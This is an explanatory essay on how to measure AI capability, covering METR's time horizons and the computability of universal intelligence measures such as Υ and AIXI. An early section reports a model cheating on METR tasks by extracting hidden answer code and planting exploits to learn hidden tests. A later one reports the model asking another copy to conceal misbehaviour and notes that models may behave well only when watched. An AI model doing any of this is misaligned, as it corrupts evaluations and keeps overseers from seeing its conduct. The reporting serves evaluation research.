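The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability at software tasks as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do most of the tasks to show how long each takes. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half.

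METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it put exploits in intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

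| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs give figures that differ by a factor of more than 23. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

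Even an honest model this strong would be hard to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the interval for its ability ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

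METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the newer evaluations of public models in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One of the new tasks is to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Longer tasks should make it easier to put an upper limit on a strong model's horizon, although nobody can write a task for every kind of work.

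### Is a test score a lower bound?

We can read a capability evaluation as a lower bound, because a success shows that the system can solve the problem, while a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt, harness or time limit. The running total for Υ is also a lower bound, since it only rises towards the true score.

The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this reading. Astra's score of 62.7% was enough to show that the model could do at least that well on these games, and the adapter showed how much better it could do. Short tests can also miss abilities by chance. If a model solves a task one time in ten, there is about a 53% chance that six attempts will all fail. Testers also rarely have much time. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks.

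But a test score can also be too high, for example because the model cheated. If METR had counted every pass as a success, it would have reported a horizon of over 270 hours for Sol. Counting every attempt to cheat as a failure gives a more cautious 11.3 hours, although this may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The 11.3 hours is still an estimate rather than a lower bound, because it comes from a fitted curve and the interval around it goes down to 5 hours.

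Training can also inflate a score if the model saw the test questions, or very similar ones, before the test, which researchers call contamination. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* discusses a possible case. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%, but unlike earlier models it was developed after the games' format became public. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, it only tied with two other models. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles. The evidence is weak because nobody can tell from Witness scores what data Anthropic used, and nobody has shown that Opus 5 trained on the actual tasks.

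Neither problem affects the running total for Υ, because of how Legg and Hutter define the score. If an agent finds an odd way to collect reward in some environment, that reward is part of its true score, since the environment's program alone determines what counts. An agent that comes with stored answers to simple environments truly has a high Υ. In METR's tests, however, a pass is only evidence that the agent can do similar work honestly. That evidence can mislead in either direction, so an evaluation's estimate is not guaranteed to stay below the true value.

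A tester who has checked a solution and ruled out cheating knows that the system solved that task at least once in that test harness. To infer that the system can solve tasks outside the test, the tester must assume something about how the tasks resemble one another.

### Missing information is not the halting problem

None of these gaps is an instance of the halting problem. They arise because the black-box tester lacks information. The combination lock is nearly impossible to test from outside, but someone who has its table of states can read off the code in seconds and can use the table to answer any question about the lock's future behaviour. With the halting problem and Rice's theorem, no method works for every case even when the tester has the complete program.

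Even a halting oracle wouldn't help with a black box, because the tester has no program to give the oracle. But testers can close many of the practical gaps in evaluation without a mathematical breakthrough. Running Astra on the same games with a second harness showed what it could do, and longer tasks may show more about the next model's time horizon.

Adding more outside tests doesn't close some other gaps. METR saw signs that Sol reasoned about the evaluation it was in, and OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured by how openly this happened, because it suggests that the developer would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model behaved much better, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and one that misbehaves only when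 nobody is watching would give the same test results, like Moore's rival machines. METR thinks testers can't settle this in an ordinary evaluation before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Does the tester have to resemble the agent?

Teachers can learn a lot about a student from a few exam questions. A student who can solve three quadratic equations can almost certainly solve a fourth, and teachers know this because they have taught many students with similar minds. Dolgikh (2025), in *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents*, argues that such shortcuts depend on a strong similarity between the assessor and the learner. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

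Dolgikh measures the generality of a learner's knowledge by how evenly its successes are spread over the whole range of situations it can perceive. An assessor can test this directly by independently sampling that range again and observing the learner's responses throughout it, but this is slow. The assessor can work faster only by presuming a close cognitive association with the learner. Without that association, Dolgikh argues, no assessor can rank learners both accurately and efficiently. If AI systems start developing on their own and perceiving things that people don't, people may gradually lose the ability to evaluate them.

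The results above give some support to this. METR describes AI abilities as uneven compared with human ones and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so success at an eight-hour programming task is weak evidence of success at an eight-hour task of another kind. Once a frontier model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even in games they could solve.

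Yet the argument seems too strong if it covers every kind of assessment. A random sample gives the average success rate over a known set of tasks with a known statistical error, and that error doesn't depend on what kind of mind is taking the test. Sampling is much worse at showing that success is evenly spread, because 10,000 random trials can miss a small region of failure, as they missed the lock's code. Since Dolgikh defines generality by evenness, the argument is more plausible for that definition than for an average such as Υ. The tester also has to know which situations to sample from, which is harder when the agent has unfamiliar senses.

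Like similarity, other prior knowledge also shortens a test, whether it comes from Moore's limit on the number of states or from reading the code. A tester who knows a lock's owner might open it within a few hundred attempts by trying birthdays first, while one who can take the lock apart can open it without knowing the owner.

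## The best possible agent and the difficulty of tasks

Suppose a tester learned that an agent's Υ is 0.4. This value is hard to interpret without knowing what other agents can score. The weights may add up to much less than 1, and many environments give little reward whatever the agent does, so 0.4 could be close to the highest possible score or far below it. The tester has no best possible agent to compare against, though that would be the obvious comparison.

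### AIXI at the top of the scale

In theory, the best agent is AIXI. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward in the weighted mixture of environments. Υ is an agent's expected reward in that same mixture, so by definition no agent can score higher than AIXI.

The argument assumes that a highest score exists. Leike and Hutter ensure this by discounting rewards and allowing only finitely many actions, observations and rewards. Without discounting, an environment may have no best agent. For example, if the first press of a button gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$ in cycle $t$, waiting one more cycle always earns slightly more, so agents can get arbitrarily close to a score of 1 but never reach it.

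How close a program can come to the best possible agent depends on the information it has and on how the score handles an environment that stops responding. If the environment stops, the recursive value still counts the rewards already earned, but the iterative value does not.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which always answers | Limit computable | Computable |
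| AIXI, recursive value | Limit computable with the help of a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| AIXI, iterative value, discounted | Not limit computable on some reference machines | Not limit computable on some reference machines, if the margin is small |

Leike and Hutter prove that the exact AIXI is incomputable on every reference machine. They don't settle whether the recursive version is limit computable, but they show that for some single environments the exactly optimal agent is not limit computable.

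Ties are the obstacle for exact agents. When two actions are equally good, either is fine, but which one has the higher estimated value may keep switching forever, as can happen with the estimated scores of two equally good agents. A program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may then never settle on one.

Accepting a small loss removes the problem. The program can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than 0.01. Once the estimates are close to their final values, each further switch must then raise the true value by at least, say, 0.005. Values can't rise above 1, so the switching eventually stops. Leike and Hutter get the same effect by rounding the values to a grid. They note that the margin can shrink towards zero over the course of the interaction, so the agent loses little value.

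A tester still couldn't run this near-optimal agent, because the approximation doesn't show when its choice of first action is final, and the agent can't take back an action once the environment has responded.

### Dividing by the best attainable score

Let $\Upsilon^*$ be the best attainable score. An agent's relative score would then be

$$\frac{\Upsilon(\pi)}{\Upsilon^*}$$

With the recursive value and a sum over all semimeasures, an algorithm can approach the numerator from below for any computable agent. It can also approach the denominator from below without building AIXI. At stage $t$ it tries every lookup table that fixes an agent's actions for the first $t$ cycles, and keeps the highest running total. No table can score above $\Upsilon^*$, and long enough tables come arbitrarily close to it. This argument for $\Upsilon$ is an inference, but Leike and Hutter use the same kind of search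 to show that the best attainable value in an environment is limit computable.

The ratio of two rising numbers can rise or fall, so these two approximations show only that the relative score is limit computable. In the four-program example, the programs have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the fourth never produces an output. Agent A scores 0.625 and agent B scores 0.55. Suppose someone then finds agent C, which earns 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 from the first three programs, and later agent D, which earns 1.0 from each of them.

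| Best agent known | Its score | A's relative score | B's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 100% | 88% |
| C | 0.775 | 81% | 71% |
| D | 0.875 | 71% | 63% |

Each discovery lowers the scores of A and B, although neither agent has changed. If the pass mark is 75%, A passes until someone finds D. A stays ranked above B because their scores have the same denominator. The fourth program never answers, so no agent can beat D, but the tester can't learn this from the output.

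The estimate can also rise. At stage 40, before the third program rewards either of them, A has 0.50 and D has 0.75, so the estimate for A is 67%. After the third program rewards them both, it is 71%. So an early estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the final one.

Another option is to divide the agent's result in each environment by the best possible result there, then take the weighted sum. This gives a different scale, because there may be no agent that reaches the maximum in every environment. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is "left", another gives 1 if it is "right", and the agent can't tell beforehand which one it is in. The best result in each is 1, but no agent can get 1 in both, so even AIXI would fall short of a perfect score.

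For a single computable environment that always responds, an algorithm can compute the best possible result to any accuracy if rewards are discounted. It searches all possible histories up to the point where later rewards hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 1%, that point is cycle 459. If there are two actions and two possible responses in each cycle, the search covers $4^{459}$ histories, or about $10^{276}$, which is more than any computer could search.

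Practical tests compare systems with an existing baseline, such as the human action counts in ARC-AGI-3. A score of 100% then means that a system did as well as the people chosen for the baseline, and a better player may still be possible.

### The simplest agent that solves a task

A low score may mean that the agent is weak or that the task is hard. Psychologists usually judge how hard a test item is from the results of the people who took it, as *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) points out. The measured difficulty therefore depends on who took the test. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives the example of choosing the board with fewer dots, a kind of task that researchers have given to animals from salamanders to elephants. Adults who are allowed to count find it easy, and a short image-recognition program can solve it perfectly.

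To get a measure that doesn't depend on the test-takers, we can look for the simplest agent that solves the task. In its plainest form, the difficulty of an environment $\mu$ is the length of the shortest agent program that earns more than some threshold $c$:

$$D_c(\mu) = \min_{\pi}\{\ell(\pi) : V_\mu^\pi > c\}$$

Hernández-Orallo stresses that a task's difficulty only makes sense relative to a threshold score. A simple rule may be enough to score 60% at a game, even if scoring 95% requires a long program.

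With the recursive value, a program can run all agents in parallel and report each one that earns more than $c$, so difficulty is upper semicomputable, like Kolmogorov complexity. Finding another such agent can lower the estimated difficulty but never raise it.

This only works if the threshold is fixed. Suppose instead that a solution must earn at least 90% of the best attainable reward. A 90-bit agent earns 0.60 and the best known agent earns 0.65, so the 90-bit agent earns 92% of the best known reward and counts as a solution. Then someone finds a 500-bit agent that earns 0.80. The 90-bit agent now earns only 75% of the best known reward and no longer counts, so the estimated difficulty may jump from 90 bits to 500. Because the best attainable reward is unknown, the true difficulty could be higher or lower than the estimate.

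The rules of a task also affect its difficulty. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, the agent has to output a long fixed text and sees the correct text afterwards. If there is only one attempt, a successful agent must already contain the text, so its program is long. If there are several attempts and the first doesn't count, a short program succeeds by repeating what it was shown.

The difficulty of a single question is harder to define. A program that always prints 30 solves the seemingly easy addition "30 + 0", and a similar program solves any other single sum. Hernández-Orallo therefore treats an instance as easy or hard only relative to a task with many instances, where memorising the answers isn't worthwhile.

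### Complex environments can be easy

An environment's complexity $K(\mu)$ can be very different from its difficulty. For example, an environment might show the agent a million random bits and give full reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity is about a million bits, but even the simplest possible agent gets a perfect result.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proves a similar result for predicting bit sequences. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. A sequence that starts with a long string of random bits and continues with zeros forever is as complex as its random part, but a program that always predicts 0 learns it, because it makes no more mistakes once the zeros begin.

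A predictor can contain the shortest program that generates a sequence and run it to get the next bit. Legg concludes that the simplest successful predictor is never more than a fixed number of bits longer than that program. He also shows that some sequences need predictors almost as complex as the sequences themselves.

If an environment always responds and rewards are discounted, an agent can contain the environment's program and use it to search for good actions. A simple environment of this kind therefore has a short solution, which makes solution length alone a strange measure of difficulty. For example, the rules of chess are short, and so is a program that searches every line of play to the end, but no computer could complete the search.

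Hernández-Orallo avoids this by counting computation as well. In his definition, difficulty is the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable policy and verify it. There are about $2^\ell$ programs of $\ell$ bits to try, so longer solutions are harder to find. Slower solutions are also harder because they take more steps to run.

Υ doesn't use either kind of difficulty as a weight. The environment with a million random bits adds the same tiny amount to every agent's score, so it doesn't help determine which agent is better.

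### For every predictor, a sequence that defeats it

AIXI is incomputable, and a diagonal argument shows that there is no best agent among the computable ones either. The argument is easiest to see in prediction. Given any predictor that always answers, we can build a sequence in which it predicts every bit wrongly. We run the predictor on the bits so far and make the next bit the opposite of its prediction.

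For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and then always repeats the last bit gets every bit of 101010… wrong. One that starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will change gets every bit of 111111… wrong. Other predictors can easily predict both sequences. Legg notes that, in general, the sequence that defeats a predictor is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, since its program only has to run the predictor and flip the result. Choosing at random doesn't help the predictor much. The sequence can always take the bit that the predictor is less likely to choose, so the predictor does no better than chance.

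So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits must have a complexity of at least $n$ bits, minus a constant. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of complexity at most $n$ bits that it cannot learn.

Such predictors exist, and Legg shows how to build one only slightly longer than $n$ bits. It stores $h$, the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. Before each prediction, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed enough bits to include the next one. It then picks one whose output matches the sequence so far and predicts that program's next bit. Programs that stop can cause wrong predictions for a while, but eventually only the endless ones print that far.

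The difficulty is the number $h$. No algorithm can supply a suitable predictor for every $n$, because the algorithm together with $n$ would be too short a description of the predictor, as in the Berry paradox. Searching through proofs fails for the same reason. If a reliable theory proved, for every $n$, that some particular predictor learns all sequences of up to $n$ bits, a short program could find that predictor by going through the proofs. Legg concludes that beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical study of powerful predictors is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

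Leike and Hutter use the same idea to prove that AIXI is incomputable. If AIXI were a program, we could build an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 in every cycle after the first departure. This environment would be computable, so it would have some weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so after enough zeros its expected reward would fall below $w$. But a different action would have an expected reward of at least $w$, because this environment alone would contribute that much. AIXI would therefore not be choosing the best action, which contradicts its definition.

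With discounted rewards and the recursive value, no agent program reaches AIXI's score, but finite lookup tables come arbitrarily close to it. So for every agent program there is a finite lookup table with a higher Υ. This is a stronger result than showing that each program fails in some hostile environment.

### Measuring an agent by the opponents it learns

In 2011, Hibbard proposed an intelligence measure based on the contest between predictor and sequence. In each round of the game, as described in Alexander and Hibbard's *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), a predictor and an evader simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The predictor's goal is to make the bits match, and the evader's goal is to make them differ. The predictor learns the evader if, from some round on, the bits always match.

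The measure sorts evaders into levels by how fast their computation time grows with the number of rounds. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader, counting levels from the easiest up. Unlike Υ, this scale has no finite maximum, because every level has a predictor that reaches it.

The predictor that does so goes through a growing list of programs, runs each within a time limit, and follows the first one that fits all the evader's moves so far. Each wrong program can cause at most one mistake, because the mistake rules that program out. The evader's own program is on the list, so the mistakes eventually stop, as long as the evader stays within the time limit. The predictor can be short even when the evader's program is long, but it needs more computation time than the evaders it learns to predict.

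The halting problem arises here too, as it did for agent programs. Alexander and Hibbard show that no algorithm can compute the measure, or even decide in every case which of two predictors scores higher. Their proof uses a predictor that plays 1 until some program $q$ halts, and then plays like a stronger predictor.

Any predictor can also be improved to learn at least one more evader. For fixed sequences this is simple. The new predictor predicts the sequence that defeats the old one until a bit doesn't match, then switches to the old predictor's choices. It learns the defeating sequence and everything the old predictor learned.

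Alexander and Hibbard argue that the levels needn't use Hibbard's particular measure of growth. With big-O notation, for example, a predictor gets a set of nested classes instead of one number, just as a function that grows no faster than $n^2$ also grows no faster than $n^3$. Getting a single number requires choosing a scale, much as using Υ requires choosing a reference machine.

### Why a small average error isn't enough

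A computable predictor could still come close to the universal mixture on average. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies what happens when an agent uses such an approximation to plan its actions. Let $\eta$ be the predictor's average excess error in bits, measured over the mixture while some training policy chooses the actions. In a particular environment, the extra error can then be of the order of

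$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

The factor $\kappa$ compares the agent's policy with the training policy. If the agent reaches some situation 100 times as often as the training policy did, $\kappa$ is at least 100. The factor $2^{K(\mu)}$ appears because a complex environment has little weight in the average, so a predictor can be badly wrong there and still have a low average error. If the environment has a complexity of 20 bits and the predictor's average error $\eta$ is one thousandth of a bit, $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$ is about 1,000.

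Suwandi proves that errors of this order occur in infinitely many computable environments within one universal mixture, and that computable predictors can make them, so requiring the predictor to be computable doesn't remove the penalty. The predictor in the proof depends on the environment and the length of interaction, so the result doesn't show that one predictor makes all these errors. Suwandi notes a separate obstruction for a single fixed computable predictor.

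Interaction makes this worse because an agent that trusts its predictions tends to choose actions whose rewards it overestimates. If the training policy never tried those actions, nothing in the training data corrects the estimates.

### Environments that contain other universal agents

The incomputability of AIXI also means that Υ leaves out some opponents. Suppose an environment contains AIXI as a second player. In each cycle, the tested agent observes AIXI's action, and the tested agent's actions determine what AIXI observes. This environment always produces an observation, so it is a measure. Every lower semicomputable measure is computable, so if this environment were lower semicomputable, a program could compute AIXI's actions. No program can do that, so the environment is not lower semicomputable and Υ excludes it.

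So Υ has no term for playing against AIXI, and AIXI gives such an environment no weight. When two AIXI agents meet, each faces an environment that its mixture excludes, so the usual guarantee that it will learn to predict its environment no longer applies. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Players who learn by updating probabilities need to give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, but the best response to a class of strategies often falls outside that class.

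Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. A program can query the oracle to check whether some program outputs a given symbol with probability above $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument. A program can ask the oracle whether it will output "left" with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer is wrong, because the program outputs "right" after a "yes" and "left" after a "no". If the oracle tosses a fair coin to choose its answer, the program outputs "left" with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed.

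An agent can query the oracle about which of two actions is worth more, and if they are equal, either answer leads to a best action. If a program never produces an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to possible outputs, so every program on the list defines a measure. The resulting class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class.

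Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and using one of them makes the whole class limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains strategies that learn to play well against each other in any computable game, even if the players don't initially know the rules. For any fixed margin, the probability that a player's strategy is within that margin of the best response tends to 1. The strategies use Thompson sampling, in which a player repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

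All players have to share the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They suggest this assumption may be more reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind.

One could define a version of Υ over this larger class, so that playing against universal agents would count toward the score. With discounted rewards and a limit-computable oracle, a computable agent's score would still be limit computable, because the estimates of the probabilities in each environment converge and the weights have a finite sum. But those estimates may go up and down, so a tester would no longer have a running total that never exceeds the true score. This is again an inference, and Wyeth and colleagues don't propose such a measure.

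The theory behind AIXI and Υ places the agent outside the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. It uses reflective oracles to extend the theory to universal agents that can predict one another consistently.

The difference shows when two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will defect. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can take their own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperate. Υ includes games against a copy of any given computable agent, since the copy is another program.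 But it scores all agents on the same list of environments, and "a game against your own copy" is a different environment for each agent.

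## Which resource bounds make the measure computable

A tester can compute a version of the score if every program must answer within a time limit, rewards far in the future count for little, and the tester knows the total weight of the untested programs. If any one of these conditions is missing, computing the score can again require solving the halting problem.

### What each limit achieves

Limiting the length of the environment programs, for example to 100 bits, isn't enough to make the measure computable. The list of programs becomes finite, but some of them may still never produce an output, and no single algorithm can compute the score to any desired accuracy for every length limit.

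A time limit per cycle deals with silent environments. If a program hasn't answered within $T$ steps, the tester enters a default answer, such as observation 0 and reward 0, and the program resumes its work in the next cycle. Every program on the list then answers in every cycle and so defines a measure. This avoids the problem that no algorithm can list exactly the computable measures. However, the class is smaller, since an environment that needs more than $T$ steps for an answer no longer appears in its original form.

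The agent needs a time limit too. Otherwise an agent that runs some program $q$ before it presses its button can still keep the tester waiting forever. When the agent's time runs out, the tester enters a default action.

Even with both time limits, the total reward can depend on whether a program halts. An environment program can run $q$ a few steps at a time and give a single reward of 1 once $q$ halts, much as the agent $B_q$ waited to press its button. So the tester also needs a last cycle, or a discount that makes late rewards negligible.

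A memory limit can replace both the time limits and the discount, at least for deterministic programs. If an agent or environment with fixed memory runs long enough without answering, it must repeat a state, and then it will never answer. If the interaction as a whole repeats a state, the rewards between the two occurrences must all be 0, because otherwise they would recur until the total exceeded 1. The tester can therefore stop at the first repetition and know the exact total. However, even a kilobyte of memory has so many possible states that the first repetition may take too long to reach. A memory limit also excludes some very simple environments, such as one that gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$, which needs an ever longer counter.

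### A proof that the bounded score is computable

The proof needs a programming language in which we can check whether any string is a valid program. One simple choice is to start each program with a header of $n$ ones and a zero, followed by $n$ bits of code. A program with $n$ bits of code then has length $2n+1$. There are $2^n$ such programs, so they have a total weight of $2^n \cdot 2^{-(2n+1)} = 2^{-(n+1)}$. Over all $n \ge 0$, the weights sum to 1, and the programs with $N$ or more bits of code have a total weight of $2^{-N}$.

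Rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and both sides have a limit of $T$ steps per cycle. The bounded score is

$$\Upsilon_T(\pi) = \sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)}\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}[r_k]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[r_k]$ is the expected reward in cycle $k$ when $\pi$ interacts with $p$ under the time limits. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps each program's total between 0 and 1. To compute the score with an error of at most $\varepsilon$:

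1. Choose $N$ so that $2^{-N}$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$, and list all programs with fewer than $N$ bits of code.
2. Choose $m$ so that $\gamma^m$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$.
3. Run the agent with each listed program for $m$ cycles. If either side tosses coins, average over all outcomes. Each toss takes at least one step, so there are finitely many.
4. Multiply each result by the program's weight and add up.

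The omitted programs could add at most $2^{-N}$ and the omitted cycles at most $\gamma^m$, so the error is at most $\varepsilon$. Every simulation stops after a known number of steps, and the method works for every agent program, including one that never acts.

For an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, $N = 8$ and $m = 528$ are enough. The tester then runs only 255 programs for 528 cycles each. If neither side uses randomness and $T$ is a million steps, this takes fewer than 300 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can run in minutes. But a program with at most seven bits of code can't do much in most languages, so we learn little about an agent from the first two decimals of this score.

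The choice of language matters because the tester has to know the weight of the programs left out. On the machines that define Chaitin's Ω, a string counts as a program only if it halts, so the total weight is Ω, which no algorithm can compute. The weights also have to come from each program's length, because weights of $2^{-K}$ are uncomputable whatever the time limits.

Moser and colleagues prove a related result for a single environment with finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of cycles $H$, and rational probabilities and rewards. If the agent does not choose an action within a set number of steps in a cycle, it plays a default action. The possible histories form a finite tree with at most $|O|^H$ branches, where $|O|$ is the number of observations, and the expected reward is a finite sum of rational numbers.

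In that proof, the fixed number of cycles limits the depth of the tree, and the finite sets limit how often it branches. The step limit makes the agent's action at every node computable. Because the probabilities and rewards are fractions, the tester can decide exactly whether one agent scores higher than another. If they were arbitrary computable real numbers, the tester could still approximate each score but couldn't always recognise a tie. Moser and colleagues suggest accepting a new agent only when the approximation proves that it leads by at least a chosen margin.

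The measure needs no time limit on the environment if we assume that the environment always answers. A tester who sums over a whole list of programs can't assume this, so the tester needs a time limit and must also know the programs' total weight. An infinite sum of fractions may not be a fraction, so such sums can't always be compared exactly. Adding a limit on program length, which is useless on its own, makes exact comparison possible again because the sum then has finitely many terms.

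The time limit also stops an agent from running the tester's gate on itself and then acting to make the verdict wrong. The gate simulates each candidate for up to $T$ steps, so it takes more than $T$ steps to reach a verdict, and an agent that runs the gate before acting will run out of time. Moser and colleagues note that the limits can be any computable function, not just constants, so a tester could, for example, allow more steps for longer programs.

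### Weights that fall with running time

A hard limit treats an answer at step $T$ completely differently from one at step $T+1$. A gentler method gives every program unlimited time but lowers its weight the longer it runs.

Leonid Levin's complexity measure Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to output $x$. Doubling the time costs as much as one extra bit. If a 20-bit program prints $x$ in 1,024 steps, its cost is 30. A 26-bit program that takes 8 steps costs 29 and is therefore preferable.

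Kt is computable, unlike $K$. For any string, there is a program that contains it and prints it. If that program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 50, a 30-bit program can only do better by finishing in fewer than $2^{20}$ steps, so the tester can stop it there. Every other program has a similar time limit. There is no such limit for $K$, because it ignores running time.

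Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, applies the same idea to prediction. He objects that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative comes from an algorithm that works in phases. In phase $i$ it runs every program of up to $i$ bits from the beginning, and a program of length $\ell$ gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. The prior is

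$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} S_i(x)$$

where $S_i(x)$ is the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over the programs that print $x$ in phase $i$.

Since $S_i(x)$ is at most 1, phase $i$ can contribute at most $2^{-i}$. If the algorithm stops after phase $n$, the missing phases could add at most

$$2^{-(n+1)} + 2^{-(n+2)} + \dots = 2^{-n}$$

After ten phases that is 1/1,024, or just under 0.001. Phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps in total, so the first ten phases take fewer than 2,048 steps.

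The same phases give a computable score for agents, although none of these papers works it out. In each phase the tester runs the agent with every environment program, counts the steps of both, and adds up the rewards produced within the allowance. If a program's rewards never total more than 1, the error after phase $n$ is again at most $2^{-n}$. The method needs no separate time limit, horizon or discount. A program that hasn't produced a reward yet may still do so, but later rewards add less to the score.

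The four-program example shows how much this changes the weights. The programs are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long. The first three give a reward after 3, 40 and a million steps respectively, and the fourth never does.

| Program | Weight in Υ | First phase in which it pays | Weight under the phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 8 | 1/512 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 23 | 1/33,554,432 |
| 4 | 1/8 | Never | 0 |

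Agent A earns 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 from the first three programs, and agent B earns 0.9, 0.4 and 0. A wins under Υ by 0.625 to 0.55, but B wins under the phases by about 0.113 to 0.077. After ten phases the tester knows that A's score is between 0.076 and 0.078 and B's is between 0.112 and 0.114, so B must rank higher. A's perfect result in the million-step environment counts for almost nothing under the phases, although that environment has a very short program.

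Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed what such priors can predict and how long they take to compute. Schmidhuber's phases penalise length twice, giving a program of length $\ell$ that needs $t$ steps a weight of about $2^{-2\ell}/t$. Filan and colleagues propose a variant with weight $2^{-\ell}/t$. They prove that it learns to predict sequences drawn from any probability measure that an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. Solomonoff's predictor has a guarantee for every computable measure, but the variant lacks one for patterns that take too long to compute.

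Filan and colleagues show that an algorithm can compute their prior in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time. Roughly, the upper bound arises because the probability of an $n$-bit beginning may be as small as about $2^{-n}$, and a useful prediction needs an error smaller than that. Programs that take more than $t$ steps have a combined weight of at most $1/t$, so the obvious method runs programs for more than $2^n$ steps. In that time a program can read more than $2^n$ bits of its own code, and the number of possible programs is exponential in the number of bits read. If some program computes the sequence in polynomial time, the probabilities don't get so small, and exponential time is enough.

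### An anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to turn Υ into a test that someone could run. They want the tester to be able to stop at any time and have an estimate, which should improve the longer the test runs.

They point out that limiting the number of cycles isn't enough, because $K$ remains uncomputable and a single response can still take far too long. $Kt$ doesn't carry over directly either, since an interaction that never ends has no total running time. They therefore add the program's length to the logarithm of its longest response time in the first $n$ cycles. The limit $n$ is necessary even for programs that always respond. An environment that checks in cycle $i$ whether $i$ is prime takes longer and longer to respond, so without a limit its complexity would be infinite.

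The test excludes environments that reveal little about the agent. At every point in a suitable environment, the agent can affect its rewards within a fixed number of actions. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random has an expected total of 0. Without this balance, a fast but unintelligent agent could build up a high total just by acting often.

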